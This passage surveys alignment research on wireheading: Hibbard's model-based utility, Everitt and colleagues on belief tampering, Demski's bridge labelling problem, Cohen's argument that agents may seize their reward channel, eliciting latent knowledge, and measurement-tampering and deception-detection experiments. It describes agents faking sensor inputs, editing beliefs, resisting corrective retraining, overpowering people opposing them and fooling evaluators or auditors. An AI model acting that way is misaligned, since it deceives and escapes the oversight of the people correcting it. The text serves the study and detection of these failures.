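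Hibbard came to this design by examining his own motives. In his 2012 paper, he writes that he cannot see his dogs but believes they are resting in the kitchen, and so judges them to be reasonably happy. He formed this belief from observations, but he evaluates the belief itself. When he watches a film, his observations change his model of a fictional world but not his model of the real one. A robot with similar motives could look at a picture of ten diamonds without counting them, because it would know that they were not in the box.

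### From a history to a score

The agent begins by looking for the program that best explains its history *h*. A candidate program *q* may include random events. Its initial weight ρ(*q*) is 2⁻ˡ, as in AIXI, where *l* is its length in bits. The agent adopts the model

*q*₀ = argmax_q P(*h* | *q*) · ρ(*q*).

Here P(*h* | *q*) is the probability that *q* would respond to the actions in *h* with the observations in *h*, and argmax_q picks the program with the largest product.

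Suppose the agent has observed 1, 0 and 1. A program that produces a 1 with probability 0.8 gives this history a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128, and a fair coin gives it 0.125. If the fair-coin program is five bits shorter, it has 32 times the weight, so the agent adopts it. After 30 observations that include 24 ones, the 0.8 program makes the history more than 300 times as probable as the fair coin does. This outweighs the factor of 32 from the difference in length, so the agent switches to the 0.8 program.

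The model has internal states that the agent doesn't observe directly, such as the number of diamonds in a closed box. Let *z* be one possible sequence of these hidden states. The utility of a history is an average over all such sequences:

u(*h*) = Σ_z P(*z* | *h*, *q*₀) · u(*h*, *z*)

If the model gives a 90% probability that the box holds three diamonds and a 10% probability that one of them has rolled out, the history is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9.

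Heinisch's average, by contrast, includes all the programs that fit the history. Suppose only two programs fit what the robot has seen. In one, which has a probability of 40%, the unlabelled switch delivers ten real diamonds, and in the other it delivers none. Under Heinisch's average, the switch is worth 4, so the robot presses it instead of earning 3 from WORK. Hibbard's agent adopts the more probable program, values the switch at 0 and chooses WORK. It would value the switch at 4 only if a single program treated the switch's wiring as a random hidden state. Hibbard prefers a single program with random events because he considers a weighted collection of deterministic programs a more complicated way to model a random world.

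### Scoring the robot's plans

With a model-based utility function, the diamond robot scores each plan by the number of diamonds it expects to be in the box.

| Plan | Diamonds in the box | Predicted image | Score from the image | Score from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 3 | three diamonds | 3 | 3 |
| REWRITE | 0 | empty box | 0 | 0 |
| FAKE | 0 | ten diamonds | 10 | 0 |
| MIRROR | 0 | ten diamonds | 10 | 0 |

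REWRITE scores 0 because the robot still evaluates every future with its current utility function. FAKE scores 0 because the robot's model takes the taping commands into account and so attributes the ten diamonds in the image to the picture. MIRROR also scores 0, even though the designers wrote no rule against mirrors. They don't have to list every way of producing a false image, as long as the robot's model correctly predicts the effects of each one.

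Hibbard notes that the utility function has to depend on actions as well as observations, since the agent learns its model from both. Ring and Orseau's agents scored only observations, so his results don't contradict theirs.

### A lamp and a delusion box

Hibbard tests the design on two small worlds made of true-or-false variables. One of them contains a variable that behaves like a lamp. Every fourth step, a coin toss sets the lamp to on or off, and it stays that way until the next toss. At each step the agent predicts the lamp's next state, earning 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. The agent's only sensor normally shows the lamp's state, but the agent can override it with either value. This override is Hibbard's simple version of the delusion box.

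During training, the agent learns that the lamp and the sensor reading differ. If it overrides the sensor for a step or two between tosses and then stops, the earlier reading returns. Something other than the sensor must have stored that value, so the agent's model needs a separate variable for the lamp. After training, the agent switches to its permanent utility function, which refers to this variable.

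With the sensor clear, the agent predicts correctly on the three steps without a toss and has to guess on the fourth. Its average utility is

(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.875.

If the agent overrides the sensor permanently, it never sees the result of a toss. It then has to guess at every step and averages 0.5, so it does better by leaving the sensor alone.

By contrast, an agent that scored its observations would tamper with its sensor. If it earned a reward of 1 whenever its prediction matched the next sensor reading, it could predict "on", make the sensor show "on", and earn the reward every time.

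| What the prediction has to match | Sensor clear | Sensor always overridden |
|---|---|---|
| The next sensor reading | 0.875 | 1 |
| The lamp in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

Hibbard compares a clear sensor only with one that the agent overrides permanently. But an agent that knows when the tosses happen needs only one look after each toss. It could override the sensor on the other three steps and still average 0.875, the same as with a clear sensor. The lamp example therefore shows that the agent has no reason to use the delusion box, but not that it always has a reason to avoid it.

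In Hibbard's other world, the agent has a reason to watch all the time. The sensors show two of the world's three variables, and the agent earns 1 at each step if it correctly names the value of the third. The visible pair usually runs through a repeating sequence of seven readings. Two true-or-false variables have only four combinations, too few to produce that sequence by themselves, so the agent can infer that at least one more variable exists. Hibbard wrote a short program that tried 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the sequence. But at each step there is a 1% chance that one variable flips and breaks the sequence. The longer the agent goes without looking, the less reliable its estimate of the third variable, so even one step with false readings lowers its expected utility slightly.

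### Why better estimates raise utility

In both worlds, the agent's expected utility depends on how sure it can be of the hidden variable. If the variable is true with probability *p*, the best guess is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. That is 0.5 when the agent has no idea and 0.99 when it is nearly certain. Hibbard takes this to be the general reason agents with model-based utility functions will not delude themselves. To maximise utility, they need accurate estimates of the hidden states, so they have to keep observing.

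The reason is less direct for a goal such as filling a box. Observations help the diamond robot when it can act on them, but it doesn't value certainty itself. It values an even chance of six diamonds or none as highly as a guaranteed three. Suppose three diamonds are in one of two glass-fronted cupboards, and the robot has time to open only one. If its camera is clear, it can see which cupboard to open and expects to collect 3 diamonds. That expectation falls to 1.5 if a picture is taped over the lens, because the robot has to choose at random.

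As long as the robot's model is accurate, a false image never adds to its score. But blocking the camera lowers the score only if the robot can still use what the camera would show. Once the diamonds are locked in the box and the robot has nothing left to do, it expects a score of 3 whether or not it covers the lens.

Hibbard recognises a limit of this kind for deterministic worlds. If nothing happens by chance, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything that follows, and further observations have no extra value under its utility function. In his 2014 book, he replies that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. This is true of the universe as a whole, but an agent may care only about a small and quite predictable part of it, such as diamonds in a locked box. Such an agent would be indifferent to its sensors, which is still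 an improvement on an agent that scores its observations and actively seeks to corrupt them.

An agent's motive to observe can also be stronger than its designers want. Hibbard suggests that model-based utility functions may lead agents to increase their ability to observe the world, not just preserve that ability. Everitt and colleagues find that an idealised agent that optimises the state of the world, and uses observations only to learn about it, may also have an instrumental goal to make its observations more informative. The diamond robot could clean its lens for this reason, but it could also install cameras where nobody wants them.

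### What the examples leave unproved

Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates his approach by example and doesn't prove that any broad class of agents will avoid the delusion box. The examples also assume that the agent has learned the right model, which he argues is very likely but not certain. In the three-variable world, for instance, the random flips might by chance occur whenever the agent takes a certain action, and the agent would then learn that the action causes them. In the 2014 book, he argues that the probability of learning the true model gets close to 1 as training gets longer.

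That argument is about an agent that can find the best program for its history. No known algorithm does this in general, so a real agent would have to search a limited set of programs and accept a good one. Its utility function would be an approximation too, because the agent computes it from the model.

The designers also have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what they care about and rely on the agent to find something in its model that fits. If nothing fits the description, or several things do, the agent may fail. Hibbard concedes that the approach will not work in arbitrary environments, but thinks designers know enough about the physical world to write suitable descriptions.

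### Tampering with beliefs

Even with a good model and a clear description, the agent's estimate of the world is stored in its memory, so an agent that can no longer gain from false observations might try to falsify that estimate instead.

Majha and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that loses reward whenever it sees dirt, so it benefits from closing its eyes. If its reward instead depends on its beliefs, closing its eyes doesn't help, because it still believes the dirt is there. But they argue that the robot may have an incentive to tamper with those beliefs. It could overwrite the belief in its memory, or replace the subroutine that updates its beliefs with one that treats every observation as evidence for the most rewarding belief.

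Bayesian updating determines the right belief for any given evidence, but Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether this would prevent an agent from tampering with its beliefs. A robot could update perfectly in a simple setting and still be able to edit the memory where the result is stored. Their experiments don't settle the question, because none offered a way to tamper with beliefs. The simulated agents, which acted in a grid world, did take opportunities to tamper with the reward signal, the reward function, the observations and the function that produces observations.

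Suppose the diamond robot has another plan, BELIEVE, in which it leaves the box empty and writes "1,000 diamonds" into the part of its memory that records the box's contents. This plan's score depends on which belief the robot evaluates.

| Plan | Diamonds in the box | Score of the belief that will be in memory | Score of the present model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WORK | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| BELIEVE | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

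If the robot scores each plan by what it predicts its memory will contain, it chooses BELIEVE. It chooses WORK if it instead uses its present model to estimate what will be in the box after each plan, because that model predicts that writing to memory puts no diamonds in the box.

An agent can judge each future with the beliefs it would hold then or with the model it has now. This is the same choice as the one between a reward maximiser and current-function evaluation. In Majha and colleagues' equations, the reward at each step depends on the agent's belief at that step, whatever produced it, so an agent that maximises this reward has a reason to edit its beliefs. The warning about such editing is correct for that objective, but it doesn't apply to an agent that judges all futures with its current model.

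Hibbard's 2014 book implements this rule with a utility function that takes two arguments, the agent's history so far, *h*₀, and a longer history *h* that might follow. The agent infers its model from *h*₀ and uses that model to score every *h*. If it inferred a new model from each imagined history instead, it might favour plans that would give it misleading experiences, because it would infer a model with more diamonds from them.

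### Judging futures with the current model

Everitt and colleagues work out what incentives remain under this rule. Let Mₜ be the agent's predictive model at step *t*, and let Bₜ be its belief state, a summary of the relevant parts of its history. The belief state could be a probability for each possible state of the world or the internal state of a neural network. At step *k*, the agent maximises the expected value of

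R(Bₖ₊₁) + … + R(Bₘ),

and uses its current model Mₖ to work out every belief state in the sum. The model may change later, through further training or through the agent's own actions. The same experiences could then lead to different belief states, and the reward function would score them differently.

This creates the same problem of time-inconsistency as a changing reward function, and again the result depends on how the agent predicts its own later behaviour. For a TI-considering agent, which expects its later actions to follow its later model, Everitt and colleagues find a path of influence from the first action to the reward at the third step:

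A₁ → M₂ → A₂ → B₃ → R₃

The agent can influence its next model, which affects its next action. That action in turn affects the belief state that its present model would assign to the result. According to Claim 12, such an agent may therefore have an instrumental goal to preserve its predictive model. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will always use its present model, which removes the arrow from its next model (M₂) to its next action (A₂). According to Claim 13, this agent has no instrumental goal to influence its model.

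Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the model, like the reward function, is private. If a supervisor could read the robot's beliefs and sent help whenever the robot believed the box was empty, the robot might benefit from a false belief even by its present standards. Claim 13 also requires the designers to make the agent assume that it won't use later models as evidence about the world.

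The two claims concern changes to the model. BELIEVE changes a stored belief and leaves the model intact, but a similar argument applies. A TI-considering robot would foresee that after the edit it would believe the box was full and stop fetching diamonds, so it would avoid the edit. A TI-ignoring robot would see no benefit in the edit, but it might corrupt its memory by accident while doing something else.

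### Beliefs that the reward function misreads

Everitt and colleagues conclude that belief-based rewards solve sensor tampering only if the reward function can correctly determine from the belief state whether the agent has completed the task. Otherwise, the agent may be able to get reward by entering belief states that the function scores incorrectly.

The robot could choose MIRROR even if its beliefs and model were accurate, because the reward function could misread those beliefs. Suppose the robot's belief state is a long list of numbers inside a neural network, and the designers have trained a reward function to read the diamond count from it. During training, the robot never thought about diamonds anywhere but in the box. Under MIRROR, the robot correctly believes that the box is empty and that the ten diamonds in the image are in a display case across the room. The reward function might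 still read this unfamiliar belief as ten diamonds in the box, and the robot would then choose MIRROR.

Everitt and colleagues see some reason for optimism, because an agent that doesn't tamper with its model keeps a stable relationship between states of the world and belief states. This makes its beliefs interpretable at least in principle. Beliefs are also an easier starting point for a reward function than camera images and motor commands, because the belief state contains all the information that the agent uses to plan. But the belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so a history-based reward function can express any task that a belief-based one can. Everitt and colleagues leave it to experiments to show which kind is easier to design or train.

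The belief state also has to keep track of the task. If the agent learns its model by predicting future observations, training encourages the model to represent the diamonds only if some possible observation could reveal them. In the grid world with fake diamonds, the agent can later clear its view and see the real ones, so their true positions help it predict what it will see. If a robot's camera could never show the inside of the box, a model trained to predict camera images might not represent what was there. Designers can reduce this problem by giving reward only when the history clearly shows that the agent has done the task, which encourages the agent to produce such histories.

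### Keeping an outdated model

The incentive to preserve a model is useful when the model is good, but it also preserves the model's mistakes. Suppose a robot's model treats glass beads as diamonds. Twenty beads lie near the door and three real diamonds lie in a distant room, and the robot has time to fetch only one group. Its designers offer further training that would teach it the difference. A TI-considering robot predicts that after the training it will fetch the three diamonds. It scores the outcomes with its present model, which values the beads as 20 diamonds and the real diamonds as 3, so it avoids the training.

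If the robot planned for changes to both its model and its reward function, it could also accept the new model and alter its reward function to count beads as well as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues note that pairing a model update with a matching change to the reward function would preserve the objective equally well, so the designers' correction would fail either way.

A TI-ignoring robot would neither avoid the training nor seek it, because it expects to fetch 20 "diamonds" either way.

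This conflict doesn't prevent ordinary learning. A robot that looks into a cupboard and finds it empty changes its belief using the model it already has, and it can plan to look because it expects to benefit. Replacing the model is different because, as Hibbard explains in the 2012 paper, an agent can't use predictions about the future to recognise a more accurate model. It would have to judge the new model's predictions by those of the old one. Instead, it has to compare how well each model explains its history. His design therefore makes such updates part of the agent's definition rather than actions the agent chooses for their expected utility.

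An agent that can modify itself may still object to updates to its utility function. Hibbard acknowledges in the 2014 book that the agent might calculate that removing the updates from its own definition would best serve its current, approximate utility function. The approximation would then never improve. This is a downside of the result he proved, that an agent will not choose to replace its utility function.

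One of Hibbard's proposals divides the work between two agents. The first learns a model of the world from a record of events and reports it, but takes no other action. Its score depends only on the record and the model, and the record is complete before the agent reports, so an inaccurate report can't improve the score. A second agent then acts using the model. This keeps the second agent's goals from distorting the model while the first agent is learning it. But once the second agent is acting, the question of who may update its model comes up again, and Hibbard goes on to propose a solution he considers better and more general.

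### The easy and hard delusion-box problems

A reader asked Demski whether the delusion box belonged to the easy or the hard problem of wireheading, since observation-utility agents solve the easy problem but not the delusion box. Demski answered that it didn't quite fit either, but that it could also be divided into an easy and a hard problem.

The easy delusion-box problem is to stop an agent from choosing a delusion box that it recognises. Demski's solution is a model-based utility function. The agent knows that what it would see in the box isn't real, so it doesn't consider entering the box a good plan. Even if it entered one by accident, it would gain no utility from what it saw there, as long as it knew what had happened.

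The hard problem arises because nobody can give an agent a perfect model of the real world. Demski asks how designers could guarantee that an agent with an imperfect model avoids "generalized delusion boxes". The twenty glass beads could count as an example. The robot hasn't tampered with its camera, its memory or its reward function, and it expects to fill the box with diamonds, but under its model a worthless result counts as a success.

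Hibbard responds to worries about inaccurate models by arguing that such models would cause much simpler failures than wireheading. In a 2013 note, he gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. Such errors give an agent and its designers a shared interest in a better model, because they frustrate the agent's own goals. The beads example is different because the robot never detects a failure using its present model, and a TI-considering robot would resist the correction.

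More accurate predictions may not remove these errors. A commenter on *Save the princess* objected that agents select their approximate models based on how well they predict sensory inputs, and that there is no reason to expect such models to get utilities right. If the robot's camera is too coarse to distinguish glass from diamond, a model that treats them as the same may predict every image as well as one that separates them. The model that treats them as the same is also likely to be the shorter program, so the robot would adopt it under Hibbard's rule.

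## Whether a learned goal refers to the world or to the records of it

Scoring the agent's model prevents sensor tampering only if the utility function picks out the right thing in that model. In Hibbard's approach, designers describe what they care about and rely on the agent to find a match, but no part of a model learned by a neural network is labeled "diamond". Designers may therefore have to teach the goal by example. The agent receives the examples through cameras, people and files, which are also part of the world it models, so it may learn a goal about those instead.

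### Goals about the environment

Arbital's online reference entry *Environmental goals* defines them as goals about results in the world, such as having one apricot on a plate. An agent learning this goal may receive only a video of the room and a reward when an observer presses a button. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) ask how to train a system to pursue such a goal even when it could interfere with the sensors used to teach it.

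In their example, designers want a system to put food in a room. They train it with a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button whenever there is food. Suppose the system can make an object that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one to both the camera and the person. Nothing in the training data distinguishes this object from a sandwich. Better sensors would be harder to fool, but Taylor and her co-authors doubt that this approach will keep up with highly capable systems. They want the system to learn a goal that gives a low score to fooling every sensor at once.

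They sketch one way to do this. A person puts a real sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the designers record which state the system's model is then in. This is the goal state, *G*. The utility of any other state *S* depends on its distance from *G*:

U(*S*) = −‖φ(*S*) − φ(*G*)‖

Here φ reduces a complicated state to a short list of numbers. The designers choose φ so that these numbers help predict future observations.

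In state A, there is a real sandwich. In state B, a printed picture covers the camera's view, a rock sits on the scale, and the system has tricked the person into pressing the button. The sensors give the same readings in both states, but moving the camera would reveal the picture. A and B can therefore lead to different observations later, which is a reason for φ to separate them. In state C, the system has connected itself to a delusion box that responds to every action as state A would. Because A and C lead to the same observations, φ may not distinguish them.

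Taylor and colleagues suggest also taking the past into account. Just before state C, the system could still back out and see that there was no sandwich, so φ should place that moment far from A. If φ can change only slightly from one step to the next, C must be far from A too. For example, suppose φ is a single number that equals 0 in state A and 10 just before the system enters the box, and it can change by at most 1 per step. Then φ is at least 9 in state C. After ten steps in the box, however, φ could have fallen to 0 within the same limit. Taylor and colleagues consider the idea worth exploring but say it needs more theoretical and experimental work.

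### What people labelled a bridge

Demski's bridge example in *Stable Pointers to Value II* shows a problem that remains even if the agent's model is accurate. An agent that learns to recognise bridge-building from camera images can satisfy its classifier with a video. Demski therefore considers a classifier that reads the agent's model instead:

1. The agent learns a model of the world by trying to predict it, without reference to any goal.
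2. People show the agent examples of bridge-building and of other events, and label each one.
3. The agent infers what physically happened in each example and learns a rule that reproduces the labels from those physical events.

If the agent later thinks of a new way to fool its camera, one might expect the rule to reject the plan because it doesn't involve building a bridge. The designers wouldn't have to anticipate the trick.

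But an accurate model of the world also includes the training process, so the agent can represent the people who labelled the examples and the file that holds their labels. It could learn the rule "a bridge" or the rule "something that people recorded as a training example for this system and labelled a bridge".

| Training example | Label | Does "a bridge" fit? | Does "recorded and labelled a bridge" fit? |
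|---|---|---|---|
| A real bridge | bridge | yes | yes |
| A video that the labeller recognises as a video | not a bridge | yes | yes |
| A video that fools the labeller | bridge | no | yes |

The labelling rule fits every row because it describes where the labels came from. It therefore predicts the labels at least as well as the intended rule does, and better when people label examples wrongly. Adding a thousand more examples of trickery would not count against the labelling rule, because each new label would also be the one people gave.

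Most ambiguities in training data are easier to resolve. Taylor and colleagues retell a parable in which the US army trained a neural network to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The photographs showed all the Soviet tanks on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learned to judge brightness. A picture of an American tank on a sunny day would have exposed the error.

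A commenter on Demski's post compared the labelling rule to a system that learns to play the piano only in green rooms, or only in rooms its trainers would choose. Designers can correct the first mistake by using rooms of other colours, but they can't correct the second this way because they choose every room used in training.

An agent with the labelling rule might ignore the river and add records labelled "bridge" to the training file. Because its goal would be about the records, it could do this without having any false beliefs or changing its goal.

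### The number on the box and the number on camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe the same ambiguity in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), for an agent that keeps receiving rewards. Cohen and Hutter summarise the argument in an article for The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. They imagine a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1 showing how good the world is. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward.

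The box removes the problem of judging the world correctly, but the agent still has to work out what its reward depends on. Every past reward has matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw, so either could explain the reward. Cohen calls the explanation based on the box's number the "distal" model, because the box is far from the agent's own computation, and the one based on the camera's number the "proximal" model.

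Unlike the agent in the bridge example, whose evidence can't confirm the intended goal, this one can run an experiment that rules the goal out. It puts a sheet of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. Its reward then matches the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, the agent tries to control what the camera sees.

The value of the experiment depends on how long the agent expects to benefit from it. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 per step and the agent gives up one step's reward to run the experiment. If the proximal model is correct, the agent can then earn 1 per step by leaving a suitable sheet of paper in place, a gain of 0.4 per step. With *N* steps left, the experiment is worthwhile if the agent gives the proximal model a probability above 0.6/(0.4*N*), or 1.5/*N*. The threshold is 30% with five steps left and 0.15% with 1,000.

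Cohen explains the argument's six assumptions in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. The right-hand column gives cases in which each assumption could fail.

| Assumption | Where it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | A narrow task that requires no reasoning about the goal |
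| It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | An agent designed to plan differently |
| It isn't strongly biased towards the distal model from the start | A chess program |
| Experiments cost it little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its range of actions is rich enough to let it take control of its reward | An agent with very few possible actions |
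| A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable one at any game it is possible to win | An agent no more capable than the people opposing it |

The first four assumptions lead to the experiment. The last two support the further claim that people could not stop the agent from securing its reward. Cohen and Hutter argue that such an agent could always use more energy to further reduce the risk of damage to the camera.

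The third assumption is closest to Demski's problem. Cohen thinks the assumption fails for a chess program because "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a hypothesis about a computer on Earth that simulates a chess game and could be tampered with. But an agent that does varied work in the real world already has to model computers and cameras, so the proximal hypothesis adds little complexity.

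An interviewer asked whether the designers could put paper in front of the camera during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal to do so, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward is whatever the camera sees when nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly more complicated than the earlier one, but it still fits all the data. Cohen wondered whether many such corrections could make the proximal model so complicated that the agent would never consider it, and said he would like researchers to investigate.

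The argument applies to agents that treat incoming signals as evidence about their goal. An agent with a fixed utility function would learn nothing about its goal from the paper. But if the designers taught it that function with labelled examples, it may already have the wrong one.

### What happened, or what a person would conclude

An agent's model may contain the facts its designers need even if its goal doesn't refer to them. In the Alignment Research Center report *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to train a system to report such facts. Their example is the SmartVault, a building that uses sensors and machinery to protect a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, then carries out the sequence whose predicted video people would rate most highly.

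Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake. But a system that correctly predicts what the camera will show after the switch presumably represents the switch somewhere in its model. People could reject the plan if they could get an honest answer to "Is the diamond still in the room?" The report suggests that reliable answers to such simple questions might be enough to define an acceptable utility function, even for a very capable AI.

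To get these answers, the designers train a "reporter", which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions about it. They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would answer all of these cases correctly. A "direct translator" finds the diamond's location in the predictor's model and states it in human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude after seeing the video and the actions. They disagree only when a person would be fooled, and people can't correctly label those cases.

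Christiano and colleagues test solutions by looking for any conceivable case in which they would fail. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool an observer, and then provides the correct label. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws. The operator exploits number 9, while the observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would get the answer wrong, but one that simulates an observer who checks all 100 would get it right. Even that reporter could miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows.

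AI assistants could teach people more physics, but the predictor might still learn facts faster than the assistants could explain them. These worst-case arguments show that a training method could fail, but not how often it would.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), including Everitt, prove a general version of the problem using the same kind of causal diagrams as Everitt's work on reward tampering. They define an honest answer as the one the agent itself considers most probable. An "evaluation simulator" instead gives the answer its evaluator considers most probable.

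They prove two results about agents that perform optimally under every change in circumstances the model allows. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn to predict them, every such agent will be an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations, training may still produce an evaluation simulator. For example, an engineer might correctly label every program in a training set as working or faulty. The agent could learn to recognise faulty programs, or it could become an evaluation simulator and learn to predict the engineer's verdict. The two would behave differently only when a program had a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

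The second result shows only that training may fail. It covers training methods that do not favor one agent over another that is equally capable, so it might not apply to a method that inspects an agent's internal workings. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables.

### When the model's terms change

An agent may replace its model with one that lacks the terms used to state its goal. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states and objects in the agent's model. For example, an agent might have to keep a room at a certain temperature, with a utility function that defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, its utility function may no longer refer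 to anything.

A goal about observations would still apply after this change, because the sensors produce the same kinds of data whatever theory the agent holds. AIXI avoids ontological crises this way, but de Blanc finds the solution unsatisfactory because the agent may manipulate the system that supplies its reward.

De Blanc instead translates each state in the new model into a probability for each state in the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. With a good translation, the agent can translate a state from either model into the other, predict the result of an action there, and translate that result back. It should get nearly the same result as if it had never switched models. The two models should also predict similar observations.

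In one test, de Blanc gave an agent a model of a corridor with four positions and the goal of standing at the right-hand end. The agent could see only whether it was at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. De Blanc then replaced the model with one that had five positions and used a search program to translate between the two. The best translation from ten runs matched the ends correctly and mapped the new middle position to the two old interior positions with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1, and all other positions had a utility of 0.

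The result would have been less clear if the goal had been to stand in the second position from the left. The new second position would have had a utility of 1, but the middle position would have had a utility of 0.503, as if standing there half achieved the goal. The translation can also preserve old mistakes. If the robot's old model treated glass beads as diamonds, the translation would probably still match the new model's beads to "diamonds", and they would keep their value. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models.

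Demski's model-based classifier would handle a change of ontology differently, because the agent would relearn it from the original labelled examples whenever the model changed. This could correct the mistake about the beads if some of the examples had the right labels. But the new classifier could still learn the labelling rule.

Christiano and his co-authors consider a similar mismatch between the predictor's model and a person's. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, a reporter can find the diamond by checking which points are inside the vault. They worry more about models that organise the world in ways people wouldn't recognise at all.

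### Imaginary cases and simpler rules

Demski suggests having people judge invented examples, such as a bridge in a world where nobody labels bridges. Under the rule that a bridge is whatever gets labelled one, it isn't a bridge, but a person would say it is. The test works only if the system treats the person's answer as a judgment of its hypothesis. If it treated the answer as another training record, it could extend the labelling rule to cover invented cases.

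Invented examples don't rule out the human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude and so gives the person's answer. They also require the system to explain its model in terms people can understand, which Demski considers a major problem in itself.

Designers could instead make the system prefer simpler rules. If people make no labelling mistakes, both rules fit the data equally well, and the system chooses the shorter one. If they do, a rule that predicts the mistakes fits better. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get five wrong. The intended rule has to treat the five as random errors. With an error rate of 0.5%, it gives the 1,000 labels a probability of 0.995⁹⁹⁵ × 0.005⁵, or about 2⁻⁴⁵, while a rule that predicts every mistake gives them a probability of 1.

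If each extra bit of length halves a rule's weight, as in AIXI, the intended rule outweighs the labelling rule only if it is more than about 45 bits shorter. With 10,000 examples and the same error rate, it would have to be about 454 bits shorter. More data of the same quality therefore favours the labelling rule, provided the mistakes are predictable.

In the SmartVault, the direct translator might be simpler than the human simulator, because it only has to find human concepts in the predictor's model. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But Christiano and colleagues point out that the translator may become more complicated as the predictor's model grows, while the simulator doesn't. For example, a program that counts the people in a room from a description of every atom could be very long.

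The report considers limiting the reporter's computation more promising. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator can reuse its results, whereas the simulator has to reason through the evidence as a person would. The limit favours the translator only if some training questions require difficult reasoning, and the report leaves open whether designers could build a dataset that includes them.

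Another proposal is to penalise reporters that depend on the predicted video, since the translator needs only the events that lead up to it. This penalty could favour the simulator if a robber rigs the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody will be able to tell. The rigging would be enough for the simulator to predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but the translator would still need information about whether the robber takes it.

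### Detecting false measurements

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, based an experiment on the vault. They generated short programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a list that initially contains a diamond. Three measurements check the list's maximum shine, its maximum hardness and whether its printed contents include a diamond. In one example, the robber removes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has overwritten the functions that report shine and print the contents. All three measurements then indicate a diamond that is no longer in the list.

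The training set contains 5,000 trusted examples, in which all the measurements are correct, and 20,000 untrusted ones. In 40% of the untrusted examples, every measurement is positive and the diamond is present. In another 10%, every measurement is positive but the diamond is gone. The classifier has to separate these two groups without labels showing which untrusted examples are genuine.

The trusted examples fit both "the diamond is there" and "the measurements indicate it is there", so this benchmark has the same ambiguity as Demski's bridge. Researchers score a classifier by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. A classifier that only predicted the measurements would score 0.5, no better than chance.

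Roger and colleagues also built three other datasets, including one of stories about an AI system with a profit target. In some stories, the system forges a bank's website to fool an auditor instead of earning the money. Across the four datasets, the best detection methods usually beat simple baselines but did not reach the maximum performance. A model trained with the true labels solved the diamond task easily, so the text contained enough information to solve it. The difficulty was in getting a model to learn the right distinction without those labels. The researchers wrote the tampering into the data, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would tamper on its own.

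One possible method is mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs a model produces for unusual internal reasons. In trusted examples, the predictor predicts that the camera will show a diamond because there is one in the vault. If it makes the same prediction because of a forged image, its internal processing may be different, and a detector could flag the difference even if nobody could explain it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the method depends on progress in breaking networks down into separate mechanisms.

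"Quirky" models are language models trained to make systematic errors in certain contexts, such as when the name "Bob" appears. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) trained detectors on the internal activity of these models as they processed trusted examples. In one of two settings, the detectors also had unlabelled test data. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), earlier experiments with quirky models found that their middle layers often represented the correct answer even when the output was wrong.

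*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead compares inputs by how strongly they depend on the same parts of the network. If a new input shares little with any trusted example, the model may be using an abnormal mechanism.

Other recent experiments test ways to uncover what a model knows but won't report. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. For example, one model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques in every setting involved writing the beginning of the model's answer and letting the model continue.

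*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier test of a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The researchers used it to detect deceptive answers from the language model Llama 3.3 70B in role-playing scenarios. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary answers, the probe caught 86.7% of the deceptive ones. Its overall score was 0.963, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

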